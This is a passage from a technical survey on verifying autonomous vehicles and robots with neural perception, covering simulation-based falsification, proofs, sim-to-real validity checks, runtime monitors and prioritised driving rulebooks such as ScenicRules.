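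One requirement is that a car with the automatic gearbox stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. When the inputs could change only every five seconds, random testing found no failure in ten attempts. By the 3/n rule, 15,000 clean runs mean that at most about 0.02% of random inputs break the requirement. GLLMPro, a tool that uses a large language model to propose inputs, found a failure with its first simulation in all ten attempts. A failing input is easy to guess from the input names, since the car goes fastest with the throttle open and the brake off. Random inputs rarely keep both that way for long enough. The statistical limit was correct, but it covers only random inputs, and an ordinary driver could cause the failure deliberately.

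The language model was less useful where the names were less informative. For a requirement that the car stay in fourth gear for a while after shifting into it, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average, compared with 48 for random testing. Khandait and colleagues conclude that no tool is best overall. No tool found a failure in a steam condenser with a recurrent neural controller (one that keeps a memory of earlier inputs), so its safety is still unknown.

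Part-X, one method in the competition, tries both to find failures and to put an upper limit on the share of inputs that fail. It estimates that share by fitting a statistical model to the robustness values, so the limit is only as reliable as the model. For a requirement about second gear, Part-X found failures in all ten attempts but still reported an upper limit of zero. Random testing needed 74 simulations on average to find a failure for the same requirement, so the true share is around 1%.

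### Proving some cases and simulating the rest

Proving that a system is safe in some situations reduces the number of simulations needed, because only the remaining situations have to be tested. If the proof covers all but a fraction w of situations, and n random runs within the rest all succeed, the overall failure rate is at most about 3w/n. With w = 0.001, establishing a limit of one failure in a billion takes three million runs instead of three billion.

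In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) study an emergency brake that uses the median of three distance readings. They assume that manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a neural network, has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. Both guarantees applied in 35% of the situations, and they ran all their simulations on the other 65%.

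After eight hours, the combined method gave a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car keeps its distance, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system. Its bound after fifteen minutes was already higher than the one from eight hours of whole-system testing. A possible failure rate of 5.4% is still far above one in a billion, and the result depends on the sensor guarantees being true.

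### Building long drives from short ones

Long scenarios are slow to simulate, and there are many of them. For example, four kinds of road segment can form 4⁵ = 1,024 routes of five segments. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) simulates each kind of segment separately and combines the results, so the same short runs can be reused for every route.

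A car that enters a junction after a straight road may be going faster than the cars in the separate junction runs. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to junction runs that start the way cars usually leave a straight. The method also carries over any history needed to check the requirement. For a rule that allows only one near-stop, this is whether the car has already made one.

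One method simulates segments of routes separately and reuses the runs across routes. It was tested with a neural driving program on seven routes and four requirements. Given 15 minutes, and with the segments running in parallel, it produced 14.6 times as many runs on average as direct simulation of the routes. Its estimates differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points from those it gave in a separate experiment with 1,000 runs of each kind of segment. The estimates from direct simulation differed by 3.9 points from those based on 1,000 runs of each route. When both methods had the same total computing time for a single route, they were about equally accurate. The gain therefore comes from reusing runs, and it grows with the number of routes.

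In the experiment with 1,000 runs, the two methods' results differed by up to 11.6 percentage points, on a route with segments in random order. The correction works only if the separate runs start in states that cars on the full route also reach. As the number of variables rises, it becomes harder to estimate how common each state is, so dimension limits this method too. The method also assumes that the controller has no memory, which excludes a car with a tracker. Errors of a few percentage points are acceptable for comparing designs but far too large for showing that failures are rare.

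### Derived specifications and probability tables

Computing weakest assumptions or probability tables takes no more computation for a larger network, because the calculation doesn't use the network's internals. The amount of computation depends on how finely the engineer divides the state. In the TaxiNet study of weakest assumptions, increasing the number of position bands from 3 to 101 made the model over 900 times larger, even though it had only two state variables.

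Probability tables need data as well as computing time. TaxiNet's table covers 15 true states and uses about 11,000 images, or about 740 per state. At the same rate, a system with four variables and ten intervals for each would need 7.4 million labelled images, and one with 12 variables would need about 7 × 10¹⁴. If errors in different variables are independent, engineers can estimate them separately with less data. Each combination of conditions also needs its own table, so two kinds of light, four of weather and three of road surface require 24 tables.

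Additional time steps require very little extra computation. Multiplying the table for a stretch of time steps by itself gives the table for a stretch twice as long, so repeating this 20 times covers more than a million times the original length.

Perception contracts don't need a grid, so they scale differently. Li and colleagues studied a drone with 12 state variables, which their reachability calculation could handle partly because it left out the network. The number of samples needed to check a contract doesn't depend on dimension. But the reachable sets still widen over time, and wide sets need splitting.

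### Better algorithms or a limit of dimension

Several results suggest that the present limits come from the algorithms. CLIPPER is between 3.5 and 1,000 times faster than earlier programs of its type. Work on the braking benchmark progressed from 2,669 verified cells to a complete answer in about two years, and Shen and Chou handled 72 variables in a fifth of a second. Different tools also get very different results on the same quadrotor.

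One argument that the limit will last is that faster tools have not changed the competition's verdicts. Akinwande and colleagues say that current solvers still can't handle the networks and nonlinear physics of real autonomous systems, and their paper on FABRIC notes that the most precise methods scale poorly. A second argument is that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can avoid exponential growth in running time in the worst case, although training can produce networks that are far from the worst case.

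A program can track a single set over 72 variables, so the number of variables alone does not seem to be the obstacle. Verification becomes hard when the set is too wide or the run too long for one piece to be precise enough, because the program then has to split many variables at once. A faster computer helps little in that case, since each additional variable to split multiplies the work.

An experiment with the swarm could decide between the two views. Researchers could give every quadrotor the competition's full starting range and five-second requirement, keep the vehicles' movements linked so that nobody can verify them one at a time, and count the pieces a proof needs as the swarm grows. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces for one vehicle. If each new vehicle multiplied that number by 1,024, six would need about 10¹⁸, and dimension would be the real limit. If six needed only a few thousand,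 better algorithms would have removed that limit for systems of this kind.

The table compares the methods as they stand in 2026.

| Method | Larger network | More state variables | More time steps | Larger images | More varied scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | Slower runs | Same number of runs | Slower runs | Slower runs | Same number of runs |
| Guided search | Slower runs | Little effect unless the search varies them | Slower runs, more inputs to choose | Slower runs | Main limit: more combinations to search |
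| Reachability without a camera | Looser bounds | Main limit when sets need splitting | Errors build up | Not applicable | More uncertain inputs |
| Reachability with a surrogate | Looser bounds, more memory | Main limit: two variables in the braking proofs | Errors build up | More neurons to bound | One more input per latent |
| Weakest assumption | No effect | Main limit: cells multiply | No effect | No effect | More samples to check the network |
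| Perception contract | No effect on the proof | Main limit when sets need splitting | Errors build up | No effect on the proof | More samples and rounds of refinement |
| Probability table | No effect on the table | Main limit: cells and labelled images multiply | Little effect | No effect on the table | One more table per condition |

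## Whether results about a modelled environment hold in the real one

More computing power would let engineers verify larger systems, but it wouldn't make their models of the world more accurate. Every method uses a substitute for the real environment, and its results hold for a real vehicle only under certain conditions.

| Method | What replaces the real environment | What must hold on the real vehicle |
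|---|---|---|
| Search in simulation | A simulator and a scenario program | Runs turn out the same way outside the simulator |
| Reachability with a surrogate | An image generator | The camera delivers only images that the generator can produce |
| Perception contract | A bound on perception error | Every report stays within the bound |
| Probability table | A set of labelled images | Errors occur at the measured rates, independently from step to step |

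A sceptic can object that this leaves the word "guarantee" with little meaning. The braking proofs concern a car whose camera images come from a small network, and no such car exists. A passenger who hears that a car provably stops in time will think the claim is about real roads. The mathematics also makes the whole result seem certain, although part of it is untested.

The usual defence is that a proof turns a vague worry about the real world into a statement that someone can test. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of published guarantees, puts the relationship like this:

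(the model meets the requirement) and (the assumption holds) ⇒ the real system meets the requirement.

The survey counts a statement as an assumption only if observations could contradict it, which rules out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably". "The network never underestimates the distance by more than 1.5 m" would qualify. Engineers can test it before deployment and, with a second sensor, monitor it while the vehicle operates. Giving up proofs wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. Ordinary road tests also depend on them, such as the assumption that next winter's roads will resemble this summer's.

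This defence works only if researchers state their assumptions, and they often don't state the ones about perception. The survey covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, with 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on checking systems while they run. It lists 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from these papers, each with one or more labels. Of the 637 labels on assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and 8.5%, or about 54, concerned sensing or perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the 496 labels on guarantees.

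The 8.5% figure is weak evidence by itself, since a paper about a controller that reads the exact state has no perception to make assumptions about. Perception assumptions also made up a smaller share of the support for safety claims than for claims about performance or feasibility, which is stronger evidence. One surveyed paper does better by assuming that at most k measurements go missing in any window of m, which an engineer can check against a log. For the car that had 5 metres to spare when it braked for a pedestrian, an assumption of at most two misses in any ten frames would be enough.

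### From the simulator to a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes an early comparison of simulated and real driving, made with the Scenic and VerifAI tools. A team from Berkeley, the motoring association AAA and LG Electronics built a digital copy of a test track in Concord, California. They ran Apollo, an open-source driving program, in the copy and then in a real car on the track. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart, and about 2% of 1,294 simulated cases violated this requirement.

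The team chose seven of these cases and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs the simulator predicted would be unsafe, 62.5% were unsafe, including one collision. Of those it predicted would be safe, 93.3% were safe. If the simulator's predictions were unrelated to the outcomes, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the sample is so small that, even if the runs were independent, 14 safe runs out of 15 would be compatible with a true safe share as low as 68%.

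The tests also provide little evidence about simulated sensor data, because the team attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to perception. In that run, the only collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The team attributed four of the other runs to planning and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would go.

Individual runs matched less well than the totals. In one case, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian was 5.85 m in simulation and 1.94 m in the first track run. In another, it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five track runs. Some of these differences arose because the platform had no suitable automatic trigger, so somebody had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

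To isolate the simulator's share of the error, the researchers simulated each of four track runs five times, using the timings recorded on the track. They compared the car's paths by the Skorokhod distance, roughly the largest gap between two paths at any point, in metres or seconds. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, and simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1 to 4. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

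### Simulators that learn from video

More recent comparisons use world models that generate a robot's next camera images from its current images and actions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, checks such a model against more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The model ranked eight versions of the robot's control network accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. *RoboWorld* (2026), which also tests eight control networks, reports a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-world scores. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports a strong correlation, but on three of the four tasks the networks tended to do slightly better in the simulator than in reality, which is dangerous for a safety claim because it makes the networks look more reliable than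 they are.

Results in a modelled environment do not always match real performance. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports that a video model clearly misranked control networks in unfamiliar scenes. It also reports that nearly all the networks scored between 90% and 95% on Libero, a conventional simulated benchmark, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

All these figures measure how often a robot completes its task. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, also measured how often the robot does something unsafe on the way, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer. They compared three control networks in 12 combinations of network, task and conditions, running each combination 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a real robot arm.

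| Measure | Correlation between simulated and real rates |
|---|---|
| Task completed | 0.91 |
| Task completed safely | 0.88 |
| Safety rule violated | 0.09 |

The same kinds of accident happened in simulation and on the real arm, but a network's violation rate in simulation did not predict its rate on the real arm. Sampling noise may explain part of this. If a network violates a rule in 20% of runs, the rate measured over 30 runs will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. The real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones. However, the simulated and real success rates agreed well, even though they came from the same small samples.

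If this result holds more widely, it helps falsification more than it helps estimates of failure probability. Falsification is useful even if only some of the failures it finds recur in reality, and engineers can check a particular failure by staging it. The DeepMind team staged two failures from their world model. In the model, when the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand, and when it was told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. Both failures recurred with real props. These examples were selected, so they don't show what share of predicted failures would recur. A failure probability is much harder to confirm, because it is accurate only if accidents are as frequent in the model as in the world.

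Learned simulators can also miss failures by generating a success from actions that actually fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) calls this failure insensitivity and tries to reduce it by training on verified failures. When the researchers left one type of failure out of the training data, the improvement partly carried over to that type if it was a weak grip or releasing too early. When the omitted type was a gripper oscillating against an object, one of the two test groups showed no change and the other had only 13 failures.

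### Measuring whether a verified model still fits

Engineers who have verified a system under one set of conditions will want to know whether the result still applies under another. Peper and colleagues quantify this. They replace each error rate in a probability table with a confidence interval. If a network gives a wrong report for 20 of 200 images from one cell of the state space, the measured error rate is 10%, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 6.2% to 15.0%. (Theirs would be a little wider, because they divide the allowed 5% chance of error among all the possible reports.) A model checker then finds the probabilities within the intervals that make failure most likely, which gives a lower limit, 1 − β, on the probability that the system meets its requirement.

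Next, they collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the new error rate lies inside the old interval. The calculation treats every error rate as equally likely at first and then updates on the new images. For the cell above, it gives:

| New images | Wrong reports | Probability that the new rate lies inside the old interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 86% |
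| 100 | 20 | 7% |

A low value can therefore mean that perception has worsened or that there are too few new images. The validity of the whole model, 1 − γ, is the median of these values over all cells. The final claim is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals raise the validity because more environments fit inside them, but they lower the probability of safety that the checker can prove.

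In the first case study, a simulated agent crosses a square 12 units wide towards a target whose position it can only estimate. It must get within 2 units of the target in 100 steps without touching two of the walls. The proved probability of success was at least 0.69 from the far corner and at least 0.84 from a point much closer to the target. Peper and colleagues then collected 1,000 runs in each of 14 environments. In the four unchanged environments, the agent always succeeded and the validity was between 0.65 and 0.78. In the other ten, the estimates had a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units, and the validity was zero. The success rate in these ten fell from 50.5% at the smallest error to 2.5% at the largest.

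The separation is perfect partly because the test left out the hard cases. The researchers counted an environment as different only if its success rate was clearly below the verified range, which in this test began at 58%. They excluded environments with smaller shortfalls because they couldn't classify them conclusively. An engineer would most want a warning in those environments, where performance has begun to fall but hasn't collapsed.

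In the second case study, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy camera images. The researchers divided position and speed into 1,008 cells and collected 100 images for each. They proved that from some states, the car reaches the top within 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.9991. In one of these states, the car is already at top speed and about four steps from the goal, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. They computed the validity from 50 new runs with the same image noise, which doesn't test whether the measure would detect a change in the camera images.

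The median is also a risky summary for safety, because up to half the cells can fit badly without lowering it. The runway crossing where TaxiNet lost the centreline covered less than a tenth of the runway's length, so a median over equal sections of runway would not reflect it. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some cells contain few new data and would otherwise lower the score. The theorem behind the two-layer claim has a much stricter requirement, that the new environment fit in every cell at once. If 100 independent cells each fit with probability 99%, all of them fit with probability 37%.

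### How a model can mislead

A model may leave out a condition, as the TaxiNet scenario program left out snow. Learned simulators have the same limit. *StressDream* (2026) steers world models of driving and of robot arms towards harmful outcomes that ordinary generation misses, but it can't produce an outcome that the model's distribution doesn't support. For example, it correctly won't show sweets spilling from a closed bag. A driving model that had learned nothing about black ice would fail to show a skid for the same reason, and a validity score helps only if somebody collects data on ice.

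A model can also have accurate error rates and still give the wrong answer, because errors persist from one frame to the next. Peper and colleagues' model samples the environment anew at every step, and their validity measure compares error rates cell by cell. The measure therefore can't reliably distinguish a detector that misses a random tenth of all pedestrians in each frame from one that misses the same tenth in every frame.

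Even a data set with realistic weather and lighting can be misleading if its states don't match those the system reaches in use, which depend partly on the network's own errors. Suppose a network that steers an aircraft gives a wrong report in 1% of frames near the centreline and 90% of frames further out, where it had few training images. Any error near the centreline moves the aircraft further out, and a correct report brings it back. In the long run, the aircraft spends one frame in eleven away from the centreline, and about 9% of all reports are wrong. A test set recorded by a good pilot, who stays near the centreline, would show an error rate of 1%.

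The way researchers collect data can hide the effect. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* trained its surrogates on images from drives in which the controller knew the true state. Such a controller brakes in time whenever it can, so these drives may contain few of the situations that a perception error leads to. Peper and colleagues avoided this problem in their original data by placing the agent or car in every cell. Their new data came from complete runs, which is why some cells had so few points. Data from the system's own runs show which states it actually visits, but engineers have to collect them again after retraining the network, because the retrained network makes different errors and those errors lead the system to different states.

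### What would settle the matter for one system

The most direct test is to pair real runs with simulated ones. Engineers draw conditions at random from those the vehicle will meet in service, let the complete system drive itself, and repeat each run in the simulator under the same conditions. For each pair, they record the shortfall, which is how far the real robustness value falls below the simulated one. If a real run violates the requirement, either the shortfall was larger than some limit δ or the simulated run had a margin of δ or less. So for any δ,

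P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated robustness value ≤ δ) + P(shortfall > δ).

Only the second term requires real runs. Simulation can estimate the first term with little effort, and a proof that every run of the model has a margin above δ would make that term zero.

The 2020 track tests show how this would work. In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car kept a larger distance from the pedestrian than the simulated one. The largest shortfall in the other six was 3.91 m. If the 23 runs had been random draws, the engineers could say with 95% confidence that at most 12% of future runs would have a larger shortfall. But none of the seven simulated cases had a margin above 3.45 m, so with δ = 3.91 m the test could not have shown that any of them was safe in reality.

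More runs would reduce the 12%, and a better simulator would reduce the shortfall. With 300 paired runs, at most about 1% of future runs would exceed the largest shortfall. The track team needed eight people for half a day to set up their scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs, so 300 runs of one scenario would take around six days after the setup, which is feasible for a manufacturer. Using this method to show that failures are as rare as one in a million would take three million real runs.

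For rarer failures, engineers have to keep checking the assumption while the system is in use. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built a monitor for this purpose. They trained a world model on recordings of a two-armed robot working normally as a technician steered it remotely to handle cables in a data centre. The model predicts the next camera and joint-sensor readings and how uncertain that prediction is. High uncertainty means that the situation differs from the recordings, so the monitor raises an alarm. *Stochastic World Models* cites the paper as evidence that failures found in world models carry over to real systems, but the experiment did not test this.

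The monitor correctly classified 95% of failed runs and 88% of normal ones on average, but the test set contained only nine failed and seven normal runs. Its threshold is meant to limit false alarms to 15% of normal runs. Because successive frames are correlated, the researchers reduced each run to its highest smoothed score and set the threshold by comparing whole runs. The limit holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the old ones, and Ward and colleagues note that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a change in the operator's behaviour can break that condition. The monitor therefore has to be recalibrated during long use.

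## Whether the system requirement says what safety demands

Even a car that meets its requirement on real roads can be unsafe, because the requirement may be wrong. Specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead of the network made it possible to write a requirement, but somebody still has to write it correctly. A proof or a failure probability applies only to the requirement as formalized, and a search finds only runs that violate it.

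The formula for TaxiNet is short because the aircraft only has to stay near the centreline. Driving among other people is harder to specify because the rules conflict. The driving benchmark *ScenicRules* gives two real examples. When a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, the robotaxi swerved out of its lane and nearly into oncoming traffic. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Both manoeuvres would violate a requirement never to leave the lane, though most people would approve of the first.

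### Rules with priorities

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving company nuTonomy dealt with such conflicts. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives a run a violation score, which is zero if the run obeys the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. If the score for speeding could only be 0 or 1, a car that had broken the limit couldn't improve its score by slowing down, so they suggest counting the time spent above the limit. For hitting a person, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still brakes.

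A rulebook can rank one rule above another, rank the two equally, or leave their order open. A run x is at least as good as a run y if, for every rule that x breaks more severely, y breaks some higher-ranked rule more severely. Suppose a car can either hit an obstacle or cross a double line. Crossing the line is better if avoiding collisions ranks higher. When the car passes a parked vehicle, it crosses the lane line if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and stays in its lane and passes closer if the ranking is reversed.

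A search program is easier to guide with a single number for each run. Chang, Xu and colleagues, in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*, give each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it. The error value of a run is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. A small rulebook might look like this:

| Rule | Rules below it | Weight |
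|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 3 | 8 |
| Stay on the correct side of the road | 2 | 4 |
| Keep clear of vehicles on the left | 0 | 1 |
| Keep clear of vehicles on the right | 0 | 1 |

A run that crosses to the wrong side and passes too close to a vehicle on the left has an error value of 4 + 1 = 5. Breaking all three lower rules gives 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which is still less than the 8 for a collision. Weighting the rules by powers of two guarantees this in any rulebook, because 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ⁻¹ is one less than 2ᵐ.

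The error value ignores how badly a run breaks each rule. A crash at 50 km/h in the car's own lane scores 8, while a bump at 5 km/h with one wheel over the centre line scores 12. The rulebook ranks the fast crash as worse, because the top rule's violation score determines the ranking. The error value can help a search find serious failures, but it is a poor measure of danger.

Chang and colleagues also let priorities change during a run. When a stalled car blocks the lane, the rule against crossing the centre line takes priority until the test car gets close, and then avoiding the obstacle does. Once the test car has passed the stalled car, the obstacle rule no longer applies.

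### Nineteen rules and a crowd of drivers

*ScenicRules* turns 19 driving rules into formulas. The rules include avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, obeying speed limits, keeping safe distances, reaching the destination and giving passengers a smooth ride. More than 10³⁵ priority orders are possible, so the benchmark sorts the rules into seven groups and lets engineers reorder whole groups. For an ambulance on duty, they can rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road.

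The benchmark has 200 common scenarios, all with two other vehicles and half also with a pedestrian. A selection algorithm chose them from 4,848 combinations of manoeuvres and positions, so that every combination left out differs from a chosen one in at most two attributes. Another 27 scenarios, these of near-accidents, come from collision reports published by California's motor vehicle department. A language model turned a one-paragraph summary of each report into a Scenic program, and a person usually had to make only small corrections.

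*ScenicRules* compares its rulebook with human judgment using data from *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021). Sixty-five people with long driving experience watched pairs of simulated drives through the same situation and picked the more reasonable one. The data cover 1,682 pairs, with about 24 judgments for each. The rulebook agreed with the group's preference in 80.9% of pairs, and the median annotator agreed with that preference in 84.1%.

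*ScenicRules* attributes much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, but these can't explain all of it. In 763 of the pairs, more than nine in ten annotators agreed. Helou and colleagues' own rulebook, with a small decision tree for pairs it couldn't rank, still picked the wrong drive in 13% of these, or about 100 pairs. That rulebook scored 78.4% overall, slightly less than the newer one. The data also leave much of driving untested, since they contain no traffic lights, stop signs, cyclists or bad weather, and *ScenicRules* had to leave out its rules on progress and comfort.

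### The effect of wording

*ScenicRules* reworded some of its rules and repeated the comparison. The original wording agreed with the annotators in 80.97% of pairs when the whole data set was used at once.

| New wording | Verdicts changed | Deciding rule changed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance: add up all violations instead of taking the worst | 6 | 1 | 80.92% |
| Clearance: define "ahead", "left" and "right" by where the car points instead of its future path | 23 | 251 | 81.63% |
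| Correct side: check only the centre of the car instead of all of it | 69 | 171 | 78.95% |

The second change hardly affects the agreement score, but it changes which rule decides 251 comparisons. On a bend, another vehicle can be on the car's future path but to the left of the direction the car is facing, so one wording applies the rule for vehicles ahead and the other the rule for vehicles on the left. An engineer investigating why a run did badly would get a different answer depending on the wording, and might repair a different part of the software.

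The researchers then tested two driving programs, a hand-written planner and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They ran each scenario 30 times, with a VerifAI sampler searching for violations. An error value of 1 in this table means a run broke every rule.

| Scenarios | Program | Runs that broke at least one rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Planner | 76.6% | 0.127 |
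| Common, vehicles only | Neural network | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Planner | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Neural network | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Planner | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Neural network | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Planner | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Neural network | 92.7% | 0.105 |

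The percentages count runs that break any rule, so leaving the lane counts as much as hitting a pedestrian, and they are not crash rates. The sampler is also designed to find violations, and the near-accident scenarios are dangerous from the start. Even in Helou and colleagues' data, only about 4% of drives broke no rule, partly because their lane rule counts every lane-line crossing, even legal ones. The share of runs with a violation is also a poor guide to severity. In the last row of the table, 92.7% of runs broke a rule, but the average error value was the lowest in the table.

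### What the other drivers do

A car's result also depends on how other road users behave. In Helou and colleagues' simulations, the other road users never react to the car. The sample programs in *ScenicRules* likewise give the other vehicles a path and a speed to follow.

Suppose the test car pulls out at 15 m/s, 10 m in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s. If the second car keeps its speed, it hits the test car after two seconds. If its driver brakes at 4 m/s² after one second, the gap is 5 m when braking starts and shrinks by another 3.1 m before the speeds match, so the cars miss each other by 1.9 m. The same manoeuvre therefore breaks the top rule if the simulated driver doesn't brake, but only a clearance rule if the driver does. Ordinary merging looks deadly when the simulation assumes that other drivers never brake, but assuming that they always brake hides the danger of a car that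 forces its way in.

Some of these assumptions are in the rules themselves. When *ScenicRules* calculates the time to a collision with another vehicle, it assumes both vehicles keep their current velocity. For a pedestrian, it assumes the pedestrian suddenly stops.

### Who caused the violation

Metzger's (2026) *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* describes a crash in which a driver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that in Phoenix in November 2026, an oncoming car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second stopped Waymo. A requirement never to collide counts all three robotaxis as failures. It could also reward worse driving, since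 a car that yields less often may be rear-ended less often.

Censi and colleagues therefore split the collision rule in two and put avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ahead of avoiding those that others cause. They tested this with a planner whose input showed two vehicles appearing about 12 m ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the oncoming lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop even if the other vehicles stood still. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more time to brake. When at-fault collisions counted more, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed, but without being at fault. An engineer can't derive from physics which of these outcomes to prefer.

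Human judgments also depend on who caused the violation. In one *ScenicRules* scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car. The standard rulebook favours changing lanes to keep a safe distance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the violation. The researchers then chose the best order of rule groups for each scenario, but kept collision avoidance and other safety-critical rules on top. Agreement with the annotators rose from 81% to 86%, though the researchers used the same judgments to choose the orders and to score them.

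### Two correct cars that collide

Vehicles can also collide when each one meets its own specification. Suppose two cars are driving side by side in the outer lanes of a three-lane motorway, and both are about to move into the empty middle lane. Each car's specification is "change lanes only into an empty space, assuming that vehicles in other lanes stay there". Both networks correctly classify the space as empty, and both controllers correctly start the lane change.

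| | Right car stays | Right car moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Left car stays** | Safe | Safe |
| **Left car moves** | Safe | Collision |

Each car's guarantee depends on the other staying in its lane, but neither specification requires that, so the assume-guarantee rule would reject the combination. Testing or verifying each car separately would not reveal the problem.

If two cars each wait whenever the other might move, they avoid a collision but may wait forever. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) analyses a similar stand-off, which could involve an ambulance and an ordinary car. Each vehicle knows the other's priorities, but there are two Nash equilibria (outcomes in which neither vehicle gains by changing its action alone). The priorities don't determine which to choose, so the vehicles need to communicate or share a convention. *Rules of the Road* (2020)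 proves safety and progress when every vehicle follows the same local rules, a condition that human drivers don't meet.

Vessels at sea already share a convention, the international collision regulations. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) derives each vessel's priorities from these regulations. They cover encounters between two vessels, so the paper also extends them to larger groups.

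A real collision between two driverless cars shows a similar gap. In a 2007 race, MIT's car pulled out to pass Cornell's, which had stopped partway through a turn. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher et al.) explains that Cornell's planner ignored MIT's car because it was outside the lane boundary the planner had computed. Cornell's car moved forward just as MIT's turned in front of it. Both cars also had faults. Cornell's had earlier reversed because of an obstacle that didn't exist, and a bug made the lane too wide in MIT's map. But ignoring vehicles outside the lane is reasonable only if they stay outside it.

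### Better rules or a limit to rules

Some mistakes in a requirement are easy to correct once there is evidence of them. Helou and colleagues' experts wrote their rulebook without seeing the annotators' judgments, and those judgments later showed that the rulebook had no rule about giving way at a crosswalk. The distance it required from pedestrians beside the road also seemed too large. All 14 annotators who compared one pair of drives preferred the drive that broke the distance rule to the one that changed lanes to obey it. On this view, writing requirements takes a long time but can be finished. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in use in 2019 and estimated that they would need about 200 to cover all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore.

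One of those 200 rules is "do not scare farm animals". Positions and speeds don't define "scare", so rules for the whole system can be hard to define, just as a pedestrian is hard to define in pixels. Ranking the rules is also hard, since 200 rules form 19,900 pairs, and a strict ranking can be wrong even when each rule is sensible. In one comparison, all 14 annotators preferred a drive that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed much too close to a vehicle on the right, although the rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above keeping a safe distance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small violations of a higher-ranked rule, but what counts as small may depend on speed, visibility and oncoming traffic.

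Collecting more judgments won't settle every question, because people disagree. In 180 of the 1,682 pairs, the annotators split 60 to 40 or closer. Censi and colleagues want public debate and regulation to set the priorities that concern safety and liability. Learning the priorities from a crowd is also risky, because a learned model can contradict the people it learned from. In one comparison, two learned models ranked hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, though 29 of 34 annotators chose the opposite.

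Existing data suggest that adding rules would solve only part of the problem. On pairs where more than 90% of annotators agreed, a random forest (a learned model made of many decision trees) was wrong 7% of the time, compared with 13% for Helou and colleagues' rulebook. Both used the same 14 violation scores, so about half of the rulebook's errors seem to come from how it combines the rules. *ScenicRules* also supports this, since even the best order of groups for each scenario left 14% of all comparisons wrong.

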